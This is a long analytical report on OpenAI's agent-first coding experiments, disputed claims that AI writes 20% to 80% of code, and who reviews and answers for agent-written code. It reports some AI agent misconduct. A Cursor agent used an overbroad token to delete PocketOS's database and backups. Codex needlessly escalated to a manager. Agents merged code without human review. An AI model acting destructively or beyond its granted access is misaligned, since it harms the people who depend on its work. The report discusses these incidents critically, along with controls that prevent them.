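The team first tried putting its written instructions in one enormous AGENTS.md, but this failed. Codex loads the file into its context at the start of every task, so a long one leaves less room for the task and the code. When everything in the file is marked as important, the agent can't tell which rules matter for the task. The file also went out of date quickly, and nobody could easily check which parts were still true.

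The team cut AGENTS.md to about 100 lines. The file tells the agent how to approach a task and where to find details in a directory of documents on subjects such as security, design and the product's users, so an agent changing a button doesn't have to load the rules for network requests.

The directory also holds the plans. The agent makes a brief plan for a small change and then discards it, but for complex work it writes a longer plan with milestones and records its progress and decisions there. These longer plans stay in the repository, so a later agent can find out why an earlier one chose a particular design. Plans also help during a single long run, when the agent has to summarize its context repeatedly. In an account of a talk by its engineers in December 2025, OpenAI described a run of about 12 hours in which Codex researched and tested an upgrade to a build tool while continuously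 updating its plan file.

A library this size goes out of date without maintenance, and the team gave most of that work to programs and agents. If an agent changed one document but not the others linked to it, the build failed. Another agent regularly compared the documents with the code and proposed corrections. The team also collected everyone's Codex session logs and had agents read them daily for signs that something was missing. Latent Space reported that the team kept only about six skills and preferred to extend one of them when a new need came up, so that everyone's agents improved together.

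### Screens, logs and layers the agent can check

As Codex wrote more code, testing the application by hand became the bottleneck. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on Martin Fowler's website, divides a harness into guides, which steer an agent before it acts, and sensors, which let it see the result. The documents are guides, and to add sensors the engineers had to give Codex access to what they would look at themselves.

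The engineers set up the application so that Codex could start a separate copy for each change it was working on. They then connected Codex to Chrome's developer tools, which let it click buttons, take screenshots and read the structure of a page. Codex could now try out a feature and see, for example, that a menu failed to open.

Each copy also got its own logs and performance measurements, which disappeared when the task was done. This made it practical to ask Codex to get the application's startup time under 800 milliseconds, because it could measure the startup, find the slow step, change it and measure again. OpenAI reported that single runs often lasted more than six hours, many of them while the engineers slept.

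Agents copy the patterns they find in a codebase, including bad ones, so a shortcut in one place soon turns up in many others. To limit this, the team divided each area of the application into fixed layers, running from data types through configuration, storage and services to the user interface. Dependencies between layers could run in only one direction. Lopopolo said most companies put off an architecture this strict until they have hundreds of engineers, but that agents need it from the start.

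Codex also wrote linters, programs that check code against rules without running it, to enforce the layers. When a linter finds a violation, its error message explains how to fix it, so the instructions take up room in the agent's context only when the agent needs them. Some checks were very particular. The designer disliked straight quotation marks in text that users see, so he had Codex write a test that fails the build if any appear.

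Build time also mattered. Lopopolo told Latent Space that GPT-5.3 became less likely to wait for slow commands once a later version of Codex could run them in the background. The team decided that every build must finish in under a minute, and tried several build systems in about a week before finding one that was fast enough. He doubted he could have done this in a codebase where people had opinions about the build system.

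### One bug in an agent-first codebase

OpenAI reported that by February Codex could sometimes take a job in this repository from a single prompt to a merged change. The post lists the steps for a bug fix but gives no example. The web shop's delivery bug can serve as one, if we assume the shop had set up its codebase in the same way.

A developer tells Codex that the shop wrongly charges for delivery on orders of exactly $50. Codex reads AGENTS.md, which points it to the document on delivery prices. Someone updated that document after last week's meeting with the decision that the limit applies to the price after discounts. Codex checks that the existing code works, so that it won't mistake an older fault for this one. Then it starts its own copy of the shop, fills a basket with goods worth exactly $50 and records a video of the wrong charge.

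Codex corrects the rule and adds tests, including one with a discount. A linter flags the new code as being in the wrong layer and identifies the right one, so Codex moves it. Codex then repeats the purchase in the running shop and records a second video, which shows free delivery. It opens a pull request with the two videos, responds to comments from people and other agents, and fixes the build if a check fails. It asks a person only if the problem needs human judgment.

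This time the agent gets the discount rule right at the first attempt, but only because somebody wrote the decision down.

### How much faster, and for whom

The team itself estimated that it worked in a tenth of the time needed to write the code by hand, and no second team built the same product by hand for comparison. Human programmers would probably have built the same features with fewer lines, so the time saved on the product itself may have been smaller. The estimate also implies a large speedup after a slow start. If five months of work replaced fifty, and the first month and a half went ten times slower than normal, the team must have worked about 14 times faster than normal for the remaining three and a half months. That is possible, but nobody has checked the estimate.

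A change in January is more informative because it allows the team to be compared with itself. At the end of December, each engineer was producing about 3.5 pull requests a day. Lopopolo told Latent Space that after the holidays, with GPT-5.2 and no other changes to the repository, the number rose to between five and ten. He later told Gupta that it had gone up by one or two, which would put it at around five. The lower figure is more plausible. Seven engineers producing five to ten pull requests each weekday would have made between about 700 and 1,500 in January alone, but the team reported only 1,500 for all five months. An increase of one or two a day would still be 30% to 60%, which supports Brockman's claim that something important changed with the December models.

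The faster pace was hard on the engineers, who were switching between many agents in different terminal windows. Lopopolo said he was exhausted by the end of the day. The team responded by building Symphony, a program that takes tasks from a list, starts an agent on each and shows a person the finished pull request. If the person rejects it, Symphony throws the work away and starts again. Lopopolo told Latent Space that this had made the team five times as productive, and told Gupta that it had multiplied pull requests by ten. The team also needed a daily 45-minute meeting to keep track of the codebase. A colleague once replaced the tool that Codex used to operate the application, and Lopopolo didn't find out until later.

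He acknowledged that in the spring the agents still could not turn an idea for a new product into a working prototype in one attempt, and that the most difficult restructuring of code still took a lot of his time. They were improving at restructuring. On one such job, which he thought would have taken him three weeks, Codex worked for about 60 hours with only two further prompts from him. He kept it running during his commute by buckling the laptop into the back of his car.

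Few companies could have copied the experiment at the time. OpenAI's engineers pay nothing for their tokens, and Lopopolo has said it is almost negligent to use fewer than a billion a day. An outside company would pay roughly $2,000 to $3,000 a day per engineer for that many. The application also didn't need the near-perfect reliability of a payment system, and a person tested each version before release. OpenAI said it did not know how coherent a codebase written entirely by agents would stay over several years.

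The biggest limitation is that the team started from nothing, so it could choose every tool and rule to suit the agent, with no old code to work around and nobody attached to the old ways. OpenAI warned that the results depended on this repository's structure and tools, and that others should not expect them "without similar investment." Lopopolo went further, telling Gupta that nobody could work this way in an existing codebase and expect good results. Much of the advice in Brockman's post still applies to old codebases, since a team can write an AGENTS.md or speed up its tests at any time.

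The approach worked again at OpenAI on another new product. At a conference in November 2026, Brian Yang described how the company had built its advertising product for ChatGPT with Codex and no handwritten code, according to InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026). Yang reported problems with slop and with agents taking unsafe actions, and he advised other companies to adopt agents gradually.

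## What the 20% and the 80% count

### Three answers in one month

Brockman gave the same two percentages twice in April 2026, but they measured different things. Early in the month, Kantrowitz asked him what had happened in December to make people trust a machine to code for hours without interruption. Brockman answered that new models had gone from being able to do "like 20% of your tasks to like 80%." At AI Ascent on April 20, he used the percentages for the share of "your code" that the tools were writing.

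When a better model comes out, the share of tasks AI can do rises that day, but the share of code it writes rises only as people change how they work. Brockman made a similar distinction when he told Kantrowitz that there was "an overhang" between what the models could do and how people were using them. He had also said that people are fairly slow to revise their idea of what AI can do. A jump from 20% to 80% within a single month is therefore easier to believe if the figures count tasks AI can do than if they count code it writes.

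He gave his third answer on *The Knowledge Project*, a podcast hosted by Shane Parrish. Metacast's listing of the episode, *Ai Goes Parabolic* (2026), dates it April 22 and shows about three minutes on how much of OpenAI's code AI writes. The show notes, Farnam Street's *Greg Brockman*, quote him as replying, "it's hard to know what percent is not."

Of the three answers, only this one is about OpenAI's own code, and it doesn't include a number. He may have meant that AI writes nearly everything, as it did for the engineers who told him in February that Codex wrote essentially all of their code. Or he may have meant that nobody can tell human-written code from AI-written code anymore, because a person edits what an agent wrote and then an agent edits the result. Neither meaning is consistent with OpenAI having counted its lines of code and found that agents wrote 80% of them.

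Brockman may just say 80% when he means "most." He told Kantrowitz that the field was "70-80%" of the way to artificial general intelligence, and two or three weeks later he told the founders it was about 80%. He also hedged the coding figures, with "like" in the interview and "I think" on stage.

### How the claim changed in the press

The Next Web combined the AI Ascent remark with the podcast answer. It reported the 80% as OpenAI's own share and said that Brockman, "echoing" the podcast, told AI Ascent it was hard to know what percent AI was not writing. But he spoke at AI Ascent two days before the podcast came out, and the sentence about what AI was not writing is not part of the answer in which he gave the percentages. Reporting the 80% as OpenAI's share probably made that share look too low. If people at OpenAI still wrote a fifth of the code by hand, Brockman would have had less trouble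 saying what percent AI did not write.

Telecomlive's *OpenAI president says AI now writes up to 80% of code* changed the starting point by saying that AI wrote about 20% of the code base "around December" and that the share has jumped since, much as Sequoia's blurb for the recording does. The headline also added "up to," which turned a rough estimate into a maximum.

Benzinga got the month right, but followed the remark with Google's announcement that AI generates 75% of its new code, under the heading "Big Tech Is Already Living This Reality." Google's figure covers one company's new code, while Brockman was guessing about the people in the room, most of whom ran startups. The similarity of the two numbers doesn't make one evidence for the other.

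### One week of work, counted five ways

Even with the wording right, a percentage of code can mean several things. Suppose the team at the web shop finishes ten tasks in a week. The developers later decide that an agent could have done eight of them, or 80%, but they gave it five, or 50%.

On those five tasks the agent generated 3,000 lines, including failed attempts and versions that a reviewer rejected. The team merged 1,000 of them. For the other five tasks the developers wrote 1,000 lines by hand and merged them all. AI therefore generated 75% of the lines written that week, but only 50% of the lines merged into the shop's code. On four of the five handwritten changes, a developer also asked a chatbot to explain an error message, so AI had some part in nine of the ten changes, or 90%. The company could truthfully announce any of these percentages as the share of its programming done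 with AI.

The Next Web offered two readings of Brockman's 80%. Either AI writes 80% of the lines that OpenAI adds to its codebase, or AI is involved in 80% of the coding work, even if it only suggests the end of a line. The article prefers the second reading because of the podcast quote. That may be right for the podcast, but it doesn't fit what Brockman said at AI Ascent, where he was talking about agentic tools "writing" code. The second reading would also count autocomplete, which isn't an agentic tool, and help that doesn't involve writing code, such as explaining an error message.

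Lines of code are a poor unit because agents tend to write more of them than they need. According to The Decoder, Andrej Karpathy, who in January reported the same 20% and 80% for his own work, complained that models build inefficient constructions of 1,000 lines that they can cut to 100 when asked. If people write 250 lines of a program and an agent writes 1,000, the agent's share is 80%. If the agent then cuts its 1,000 lines to 100 without changing what the program does, its share falls to 29%.

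Counting tasks has the opposite problem, since it treats small and large ones alike. If eight tasks take an hour each and two take three working days each, an agent that can do only the eight short ones can do 80% of the tasks, but those make up only 14% of the hours.

### Getting from 20% to 80%, with and without more code

Even if everyone agreed to count merged lines, a rise from 20% to 80% would not show how much more software a team was producing. Suppose people on a team write 1,000 lines in a month and AI writes 250, so AI's share is 20%. The table shows three ways that share could reach 80%.

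| | Lines by people | Lines by AI | Total lines | AI share of lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 250 | 1,250 | 20% |
| People write as much as before | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 80% |
| People write half as much | 500 | 2,000 | 2,500 | 80% |
| The total stays the same | 250 | 1,000 | 1,250 | 80% |

If people keep writing as much code as before, AI has to write 16 times as much to go from 20% to 80% of the total, and the team produces four times as much code. If the total stays the same, AI writes four times as much and people write a quarter of what they used to. The percentages would be the same in both cases, but the first team would have a lot more code to review and maintain, while the second would have a lot more time.

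In all three cases the ratio of AI lines to human lines grows sixteenfold, from 1:4 to 4:1, which makes a jump from 20% to 80% in one month a very strong claim if it refers to lines. That claim doesn't have to be about productivity, although The Next Web calls the reading based on lines "a productivity claim." In the last row of the table, the team produces no more code than before, and whether it is more productive depends on what people do with the time they save.

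Karpathy's experience falls between the extremes. He wrote much less code by hand, but he said the main effect was that he could do more, including projects that would not have been worth the effort before. Code for such projects adds to the AI total without replacing anything a person would have written. A programmer who spends the Christmas break building small tools with an agent can therefore reach 80% without handing over most of their paid work.

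### What Google counts

Several other companies have said what share of their code comes from AI. The table lists some of these figures and what each one counts, as far as anyone has said.

| Date | Who | AI share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Google engineers | 50% | Characters entered in the code editor, without pasted text |
| October 2024 | Sundar Pichai, Google | Over 25% | New code that engineers then reviewed and accepted |
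| March 2025 | Google engineers | 28.7% or 70.6% | Characters, with or without pasted text |
| April 2025 | Satya Nadella, Microsoft | About 30% | Code at Microsoft |
| January 2026 | Boris Cherny, Anthropic | 100% | His own code |
| January 2026 | Anthropic spokesperson | 70% to 90% | Code across the company |
| February 2026 | Alphabet's finance chief | About 50% | Code by coding agents, which engineers then reviewed |
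| April 2026 | Sundar Pichai, Google | 75% | New code that engineers approved |

Google's early figures look strange because the share seems to halve within four months while the tools were improving. The 50% comes from *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) and covers code completion. Chandra and Tabachnyk divided the characters that engineers accepted from AI suggestions by the total of accepted and typed characters, leaving out pasted text. In October 2024, Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors that AI was generating more than a quarter of new code, according to TechRadar's *Alphabet CEO says more than a quarter of new code at Google*.

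*Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026) contains the likely explanation. It reports the result both ways for the same four weeks in March 2025. AI completion accounted for 28.7% of characters when the total included pasted text, other than whole files and pastes of 1,000 characters or more, and for 70.6% when it included no pasted text. These percentages imply that, of every 100 characters, about 29 came from AI suggestions, while engineers typed 12 and pasted 59.

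An engineer who copies a function from one file to another has not written anything new, which is a reason to leave pasted text out of the count. But the AI didn't write the function either, so leaving it out overstates the AI share of the finished file. Some of the pasted text may also have come from a chatbot, in which case 28.7% is too low. Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* that Pichai was citing about 30% in 2025. That is so close to 28.7% that he was probably using the count with pasted text, although Google doesn't appear to have confirmed it.

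The share can also change while the model stays the same. Tabachnyk and colleagues stored and reused suggestions so that more of them reached engineers in time. This raised the AI share of characters by 41%, an increase that would turn 20% into 28%. They call the share a proxy for productivity and measure productivity separately, for example by how many code changes a developer submits each month.

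Code completion also complicates Brockman's starting point of 20%. The 80% of coding that Karpathy had not yet given to agents was "manual+autocomplete," in the words that addyo quotes, and autocomplete is AI too. If it supplied half the characters in that 80%, as it did at Google in June 2024, AI as a whole was already writing about 60% of his code in November. This is only an illustration, since nobody has published data on Karpathy's keystrokes. But Brockman, like Karpathy, was talking about agentic tools, and the headlines that changed this to "AI" made the change look larger than either man had said.

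### Google's figures since agents arrived

By early 2026, Google was describing its figures in terms of agents. Computer Weekly reported that Anat Ashkenazi, the finance chief of its parent company Alphabet, said coding agents wrote about half of the company's code and its engineers then reviewed it. On April 22, two days after AI Ascent, Pichai announced the 75%. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) gives the figures as 25% in 2024, 50% in the fall of 2025 and 75% in April 2026.

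The series may not count the same thing throughout, even though it looks smooth. With code completion, the editor can record every character that an engineer types or accepts. An agent changes whole files by itself, and there may be no typing to compare it with. Google's April description, "AI-generated and approved by engineers," doesn't specify whether the unit is a line, a file or a whole change, or how to count a line that an agent drafted and an engineer rewrote.

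Even taken at face value, Google's figures show a much slower rise than the one Brockman described. The ratio of AI code to other code tripled in about half a year, from 1:1 in the fall to 3:1 in April, while Brockman's percentages imply a sixteenfold increase in a month. Ashkenazi's 50% in February matched the figure for the previous fall, so there is no sign of a December jump, unless she was repeating an old number. Habits are hard to change in a month at an enormous company with code going back decades, and Google has little in common with the startups at AI Ascent.

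### From 30% to 100% at other companies

Meta was aiming for a share similar to Google's by the middle of 2026, according to Semafor. A target like this can affect how the share is later measured. There are many ways to count, and if managers want to see 75%, teams have a reason to choose a generous one.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, first used 90% in March 2025, as a forecast for programming in general. The Next Web reports that he also said that year that AI was writing 90% of the code at Anthropic and would write 100% within months. According to *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026), Cherny wrote in January 2026 that "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code came from AI, while a company spokesperson put the share at 70% to 90%. The spokesperson's range is more useful for the company as a whole, because Cherny works on the coding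 agent itself and probably sees more of its most enthusiastic users. Even in its own codebase, Claude Code had written about 90% of the code.

Cherny's figure for his own work is more precise than most. He no longer made even small edits by hand, and said he had submitted 22 pull requests one day and 27 the day before, all written entirely by Claude. An OpenAI researcher who posts on X as roon also answered "100%" when someone asked what share of his coding AI did. Both men were describing their own code, so there is little doubt about what 100% means. But one very productive engineer's figure is weak evidence of how much code AI writes for his colleagues.

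The figures from outside the AI labs were much lower. Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, gave about 30% in April 2025, and Salesforce gave a similar figure. Nolan also cites a study in the journal *Science* which found that AI had written about 29% of the Python functions it examined from programmers in the United States, and less in other countries. The researchers looked at the code instead of asking the companies, but *Science* published the study in January 2026, too soon to show what had happened in December.

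A survey by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, found a higher share with a broader question. The 1,149 respondents estimated that AI had "generated or significantly assisted" an average of 42% of the code they contributed in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (October 2026). That description covers both an agent that writes a whole feature and a chatbot that helps repair one. According to the same article, no one has measured the share for the industry as a whole.

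### The case against the figure

Brockman never defined his figure, so critics are right to question what it means. They also point to OpenAI's financial interest in the claim. The Next Web notes that OpenAI was aiming to go public at a valuation of up to $1 trillion, and that it used claims about AI coding to help justify its heavy spending on computing power.

Outsiders also can't check such a number. Han-Chung Lee, a machine learning engineer, has argued that nobody can independently audit companies' internal AI productivity numbers, and that companies typically produce them to meet adoption targets. Meta's target shows how that could happen. Brockman's estimate is even harder to check, because he didn't say which company's or group's code it covers.

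The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, objects that code can compile and pass its tests without being correct, secure or easy to maintain. Brockman's percentages don't measure these qualities, so a line that someone has to replace next week counts as much as one that lasts ten years. Karpathy had given a similar warning in his own enthusiastic account, predicting a flood of code that is "almost right, but not quite" and a good deal of "AI hype productivity theater."

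### The witnesses

The best reply is that several people, not all of them at OpenAI, noticed the same change at about the same time. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy, until recently a skeptic, as saying in February that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since," with "a number of asterisks." Cherny, who works for OpenAI's main competitor in coding, gives the credit to Claude.

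These accounts are less independent than they look. Cherny posted his 100% in reply to Karpathy, so each knew what the other was saying. According to Sequoia Capital, both also attended AI Ascent, so the idea was already familiar at the event where Brockman spoke. Anthropic and OpenAI compete over whose agent is better, but both gain if everyone believes that agents write most code.

The developer Obie Fernandez described a similar change before Karpathy did. Willison (2025) quoted him on December 13, two days after the release of GPT-5.2 and more than six weeks before Karpathy's post, so he could not have been repeating Karpathy's numbers. Fernandez said that typing code with his own fingers now felt like a waste of his time, and that with his experience, what he had to offer was judgment. He gave no numbers of his own, though, and he was describing very experienced programmers who care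 more about the decisions than about the typing.

These accounts are good evidence that some skilled programmers changed how they worked in late 2025, but they don't establish that the change was from 20% to 80%. Only Karpathy's account gives both numbers, and they are for one person. Brockman's remark is most plausibly a rough estimate of how much coding an engaged programmer could hand to an agent before and after the new models. That reading explains how he could say "tasks" in one interview and "code" in the next without changing the percentages.

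### Why company-wide returns are a different question

Critics also cite studies that found little benefit from AI at most companies. The Next Web contrasts Brockman's figure with two of them. In the first, which the National Bureau of Economic Research published in February 2026, four out of five companies that were actively using AI said it had not measurably changed their productivity. A 2025 MIT study concluded that 95% of corporate AI pilot programs had produced no return.

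Their timing alone makes these studies a poor test. The MIT study came out before the December models existed, and a paper from February could have captured very little of what companies did with those models. The studies also cover every use of AI in a business, including customer service chatbots and tools for summarizing meetings.

Coding is a small part of what most companies do. A company with 1,000 employees might have 50 programmers who spend two days of each five-day week writing code. That coding adds up to the work of 20 full-time people. If agents halved the coding time, the company would save the work of ten people, or 1% of its workforce. The programmers would certainly notice, but an executive filling in a survey about the whole company might not.

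The studies are relevant to a stronger claim, that AI coding has already made companies more profitable or let them manage with far fewer people. The Next Web makes this connection when it warns that companies may be laying off engineers faster than the actual gains justify. But a company in the situation shown in the table's last row could go from 20% to 80% AI-written code, release no more software than before, and truthfully report that AI had made no measurable difference to its output.

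## Who checks the code and who answers for it

### The rule Brockman gave at AI Ascent

According to the transcript *OpenAI's Greg Brockman*, Lin followed the percentages by asking how OpenAI used Codex differently from everyone else. Brockman said OpenAI wants "a human to be accountable for all code that gets merged." He rejected both using the tools blindly and refusing to use them. A company that merges whatever its agents produce will sooner or later ship something that nobody there understands, and one that bans agents gives up the speed he had just described.

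Brockman had already included the rule in the advice to OpenAI's staff that he posted in February, along with two other requirements. Reviewers were to hold agents' code to the same standard as code written by people, and authors had to understand what they submitted.

Codex may have written every line of the web shop's delivery fix, but the "author" here is the developer who asked for it. If the shop overcharges someone next week, she has to answer for it, and "Codex wrote that" is not an excuse. Under the February version, she should also be able to explain why the $50 limit applies to the price after discounts.

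The rule does not promise that people at OpenAI check all the code, though some press reports of the talk made it sound that way. A person can be accountable for code without having reviewed it. Accountability starts when the code is merged and lasts as long as it runs, while review comes before the merge, and an agent can do it too. A person can also review code without reading every line. The reviewer at the web shop caught the missing discount because of what the team had said in a meeting, and could have caught it from a good description of the change without opening the code.

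By February, Codex was reviewing every pull request at OpenAI, according to Sherwin Wu in *OpenAI's head of platform engineering on the next 12-24 months of AI* (2026). Wu leads engineering for the company's API platform, which lets other companies' programs use its models. The episode notes, Lenny's Podcast's *Engineers are becoming sorcerers* (2026), add that OpenAI had cut the time for a code review from 10–15 minutes to 2–3. This is presumably the time a person spends on one pull request, which would mean people were still looking at the changes, but briefly.

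### Merging without a human reviewer

The team that built a product without handwritten code went further. OpenAI said in its February account of the experiment that people on the team could review pull requests but didn't have to, and that agents had taken over almost all of the reviewing.

When Codex finishes a change, it reviews its own work, then requests reviews from other agents, some running on the engineer's computer and some in the cloud. It responds to their comments and any from people, revises the code and requests further reviews until all the agent reviewers approve the change. It often then merges the pull request itself.

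The harness team let few checks block a merge. Most teams hold a change back until every test passes, even though some tests are *flaky*, meaning that they occasionally fail when the code is fine. The harness team often merged despite such failures and dealt with them in a later run. OpenAI reasoned that when agents produce far more than people can look at, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive." It acknowledged that this would be irresponsible for a team that produces code slowly.

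Suppose a human check delays each change by two hours and catches a fault in one change out of 20. The changes then spend a total of 40 hours waiting for every fault caught, and in the meantime other agents are editing the same files. If an agent can repair a fault within half an hour of someone noticing it, merging first is the better choice for an internal tool. In a shop that has just overcharged 5,000 customers, the repair still takes half an hour, but the refunds and apologies take much longer. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

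Agent reviewers are good at finding faults that someone has described in advance, such as a network request without a timeout or code in the wrong layer, and they don't tire after many pull requests. But they work from the same repository as the agent that wrote the code, so they can miss requirements that nobody recorded there. If nobody has written down that the delivery limit applies after discounts, five agents can review the web shop's fix and all approve it, and adding more wouldn't help. If the author and the reviewers are all the same model, they may also miss the same faults, which is less likely with two people.

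People still decided what to build, turned user feedback into conditions a change had to meet, and checked the results. They read much less of the code than a conventional team would.

### Fridays spent on slop

For a while, the harness team spent every Friday cleaning up what OpenAI called "AI slop." Slop is output that works or looks right, and so usually passes tests, but is poorly made and hard to maintain.

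The web shop, for example, has two copies of the delivery rule and works until somebody changes only one. Since Codex imitates the code it finds, it may add a third copy for the mobile app, and every later change to the rule would then need three edits.

Setting aside one day a week for cleaning stops being enough as agents write more code. If one day is enough to clean up after four days of work, and the slop grows in proportion to the code, then doubling the agents' output means cleaning takes a third of the week. If they produce five times as much, it takes more than half.

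So the team wrote down what it calls "golden principles" and had Codex enforce them. One is to use shared components instead of writing a new helper each time, which would have prevented the shop's second copy. Another is to check the form of incoming data where it enters the program. Otherwise, an agent might assume that every order has a discount field, and if some orders don't, the code may run for weeks before it fails.

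Background tasks now regularly search the code for departures from these principles, update a document that grades the quality of each part of the product, and open small pull requests with repairs. OpenAI said a person could review most of these pull requests in under a minute, after which they merged automatically. It compared technical debt, the future work that shortcuts create, to a high-interest loan that is best paid off a little at a time.

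This is a sensible way to deal with known kinds of slop. But people wrote the principles after noticing problems, so someone still has to notice the next one. OpenAI did not publish how much slop people used to remove on Fridays, how much the automated process finds, or how much both miss.

### Whether the team was following the rule

OpenAI published its account of the harness team on February 11, soon after Brockman's post, and the two are compatible on accountability. An engineer describes each task and starts the agent, so there is normally someone to answer for the result. That engineer can decide how much checking a change needs. A screenshot may be enough for a new button color, while a change to how the product stores passwords deserves a careful reading.

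The head of an engineering department already answers for code she has never read, relying on tests, reports and her staff's judgment. But she also relies on engineers who can explain their decisions a month later and who have reputations to protect. An agent has no reputation to lose, and the team had to rely on the plans in the repository for the reasons behind its decisions.

The requirement that authors understand what they submit is harder to reconcile with the team's practice. An engineer who has seen a video of a feature working and knows that the tests passed understands what the change does, but she may not understand how it works, which she needs to know when it breaks in a way the tests didn't cover. OpenAI also accepted code that didn't match its engineers' taste, as long as it was correct, maintainable and readable for future agents. A reviewer applying the standard for human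 code would probably have sent some of it back.

Responsibility is least clear for the automatic repairs. A scheduled task starts them, so no one has asked for that particular change. OpenAI hasn't said who is accountable if such a repair breaks something. Presumably it is whoever approved it, but that person, the only one involved, may have looked at it for less than a minute.

The team was an experiment with an internal product, so it may have had permission to depart from the rule. Brockman's post gave advice to the whole company, and OpenAI's account of the team does not mention the post.

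### How much code one engineer answers for

The team's engineers no longer read every line because there is too much new code. By the team's own figures, a million lines came from 1,500 pull requests, an average of about 670 lines each. At 3.5 pull requests a day, each engineer is responsible for about 2,300 new lines daily.

SmartBear, which sells code review software, recommends reviewing no more than 500 lines an hour. The guideline goes back to a study of code reviews at Cisco, the network equipment maker. The table shows how long the team's code would take to review at that speed.

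| What the engineer reads | Lines per day | Hours per day |
|---|---|---|
| All of their own changes | 2,300 | 4.7 |
| Their own changes without the Markdown documents | 1,750 | 3.5 |
| All of their own changes at five pull requests a day | 3,300 | 6.7 |
| All of their own changes and a colleague's | 4,700 | 9.3 |

The second row leaves out the roughly 250,000 lines of Markdown that Lopopolo mentioned. The third row uses the lower of his two figures for the team's pace after the December models arrived. The last row is closest to a traditional arrangement, in which the author understands the change and a second person reviews it. That arrangement takes more than a full working day, not counting the time the engineer spends describing new tasks to an agent.

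The size of the repository is only a rough guide to how much code the agents changed. Estimates based on it understate what reviewers would have read, because a line that Codex rewrote four times counts once and deleted code doesn't count at all. The repository also contains files that nobody needs to review closely, such as an automatically generated description of the database and reference texts about outside libraries. The daily figure could be well above or below 2,300 lines, but it would have to be several times lower before careful reading became a small part of the job.

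The shorter reviews Wu described lead to a similar conclusion. At 500 lines an hour, a person can read about 17 to 25 lines in two to three minutes, which is enough for the delivery fix. Reading 670 lines in that time would require reading four or five lines every second. Either pull requests on most of OpenAI's teams are much smaller than the harness team's, or reviewers mostly read Codex's comments and a summary.

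### Human attention as the bottleneck

Sequoia titled the recording of Brockman's talk "Why Human Attention Is the New Bottleneck." He argued that as agents take over more of the work, progress depends increasingly on how much attention people can give them. OpenAI had made the same point in its account of the harness team, calling human time and attention "our one truly scarce resource." Every's *Transcript* interview with Sottiaux and Ambrosino from the Codex team has a chapter titled "Code review is the next bottleneck for coding agents."

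Brockman illustrated the problem with a story about Codex escalating to a colleague's manager after only two minutes without a reply. A software request that gets no reply for two minutes has usually failed, so trying elsewhere is reasonable, but a person who hasn't replied in that time may be in a meeting or getting coffee. Escalating took the agent almost no effort, but it interrupted the manager and probably annoyed the colleague.

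The story shows a weakness in the idea that agents will simply ask when they need a person's judgment. The agent has to recognize which questions are worth an interruption, whom to ask and how long to wait. It may guess about discounts when it should ask, or ask so often that it uses up the attention it was supposed to save.

Lenny's Podcast describes OpenAI engineers who often run 10 to 20 agents in parallel. Suppose each agent needs an answer every half hour and each answer takes the engineer three minutes. Ten agents then take up the engineer's whole hour, and 20 would require two hours of answering every hour. Faster agents make this worse, because they reach their next question sooner. The engineer can make questions rarer, for instance by recording each answer in the repository, or let the agents make more decisions themselves, and the harness team did both.

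The problem continued at OpenAI after the talk. On August 1, Willison (2026) quoted a post in which Brockman said many people at the company had connected their ChatGPT to Slack. Employees really disliked it when a coworker's ChatGPT asked them for help, even with work they would have been "perfectly happy" to do if the coworker had asked. Brockman concluded people want AI to save them time or improve the time they spend together, and don't want it to come between them.

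This suggests that people's willingness to give attention depends on more than the time it takes. A favor for a colleague is part of a relationship, and the colleague will probably return it. Answering a request from the colleague's software takes the same amount of work but offers less in return. An accountable human has the same problem if the job becomes approving a stream of requests from machines.

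### The deleted database

Brockman can't have mentioned the accident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, though his talk is sometimes connected with it. He spoke on April 20, and the AI Incident Database dates the accident to April 24. The company's founder, Jeremy Crane, wrote about it on X the next day. Only The Next Web's mistaken date for the talk, April 30, would put it after the accident. Any mention of PocketOS in coverage of the talk therefore came from the reporters.

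A coding agent from Cursor, reportedly running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system used to test changes. It used an access token with very broad permissions to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. The volume held the database that customers depended on and its backups. The deletion took about nine seconds and disrupted the business for 30 hours, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). Railway helped recover the data and added safeguards.

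The agent deleted the database with a command it ran while working, before there was any finished code to review or merge. The accountability rule covers only merged code, so a company also has to limit what agents can do while they work. Here, a token that worked only for the staging environment would have prevented the deletion. The safe default settings in Brockman's February targets address this kind of risk.

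### Brockman's version of September 2026

Brockman returned to the subject in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, published on September 4, the day after OpenAI announced its model Astra. He said OpenAI had used its own model to help design its AI chip, Jalapeño. About a month before a deadline, the model had improved part of the design. The team knew the result was correct but didn't know exactly what the model had done. The team could use the month to read the changes or let the model look for more improvements.

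The team chose more improvements and read the changes afterward. Many were on the engineers' own list of improvements they would never have had time to make. During that month, the team relied on design work that no one had fully read.

The interviewer asked whether people defending computer systems against attack would also have to trust AI completely. Brockman said that using code nobody had fully inspected could be acceptable with enough guardrails and "the appropriate compensating controls." But he thought it very important that people understand the system they are creating and feel accountable for it. In his view, the people who run a company have to answer for what happens there.

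This keeps the accountability required in February, but authors now had to understand the system rather than everything they submitted, and parts of the code could remain unread. That is much closer to what the harness team was already doing. However, Brockman was answering a question about security and chips, and he didn't say that OpenAI had changed its rule for merging code.

The chip is also an unusually favorable example. Chip designers have methods for verifying that a modified circuit still does what the original did, and Brockman said OpenAI had written its design specifically to allow this. Most software has no complete description to check it against. The web shop's tests, for example, didn't cover discounts. Leaving code unread is reasonable when there is another way to show that it is correct, but ordinary business software often has none.

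He also warned that guidance for agents can become outdated. During the year, OpenAI had painstakingly written skills to teach its models how the company does things, and several of them made Astra perform worse. A team that relies on written rules instead of reading code has to keep checking that the rules still help.

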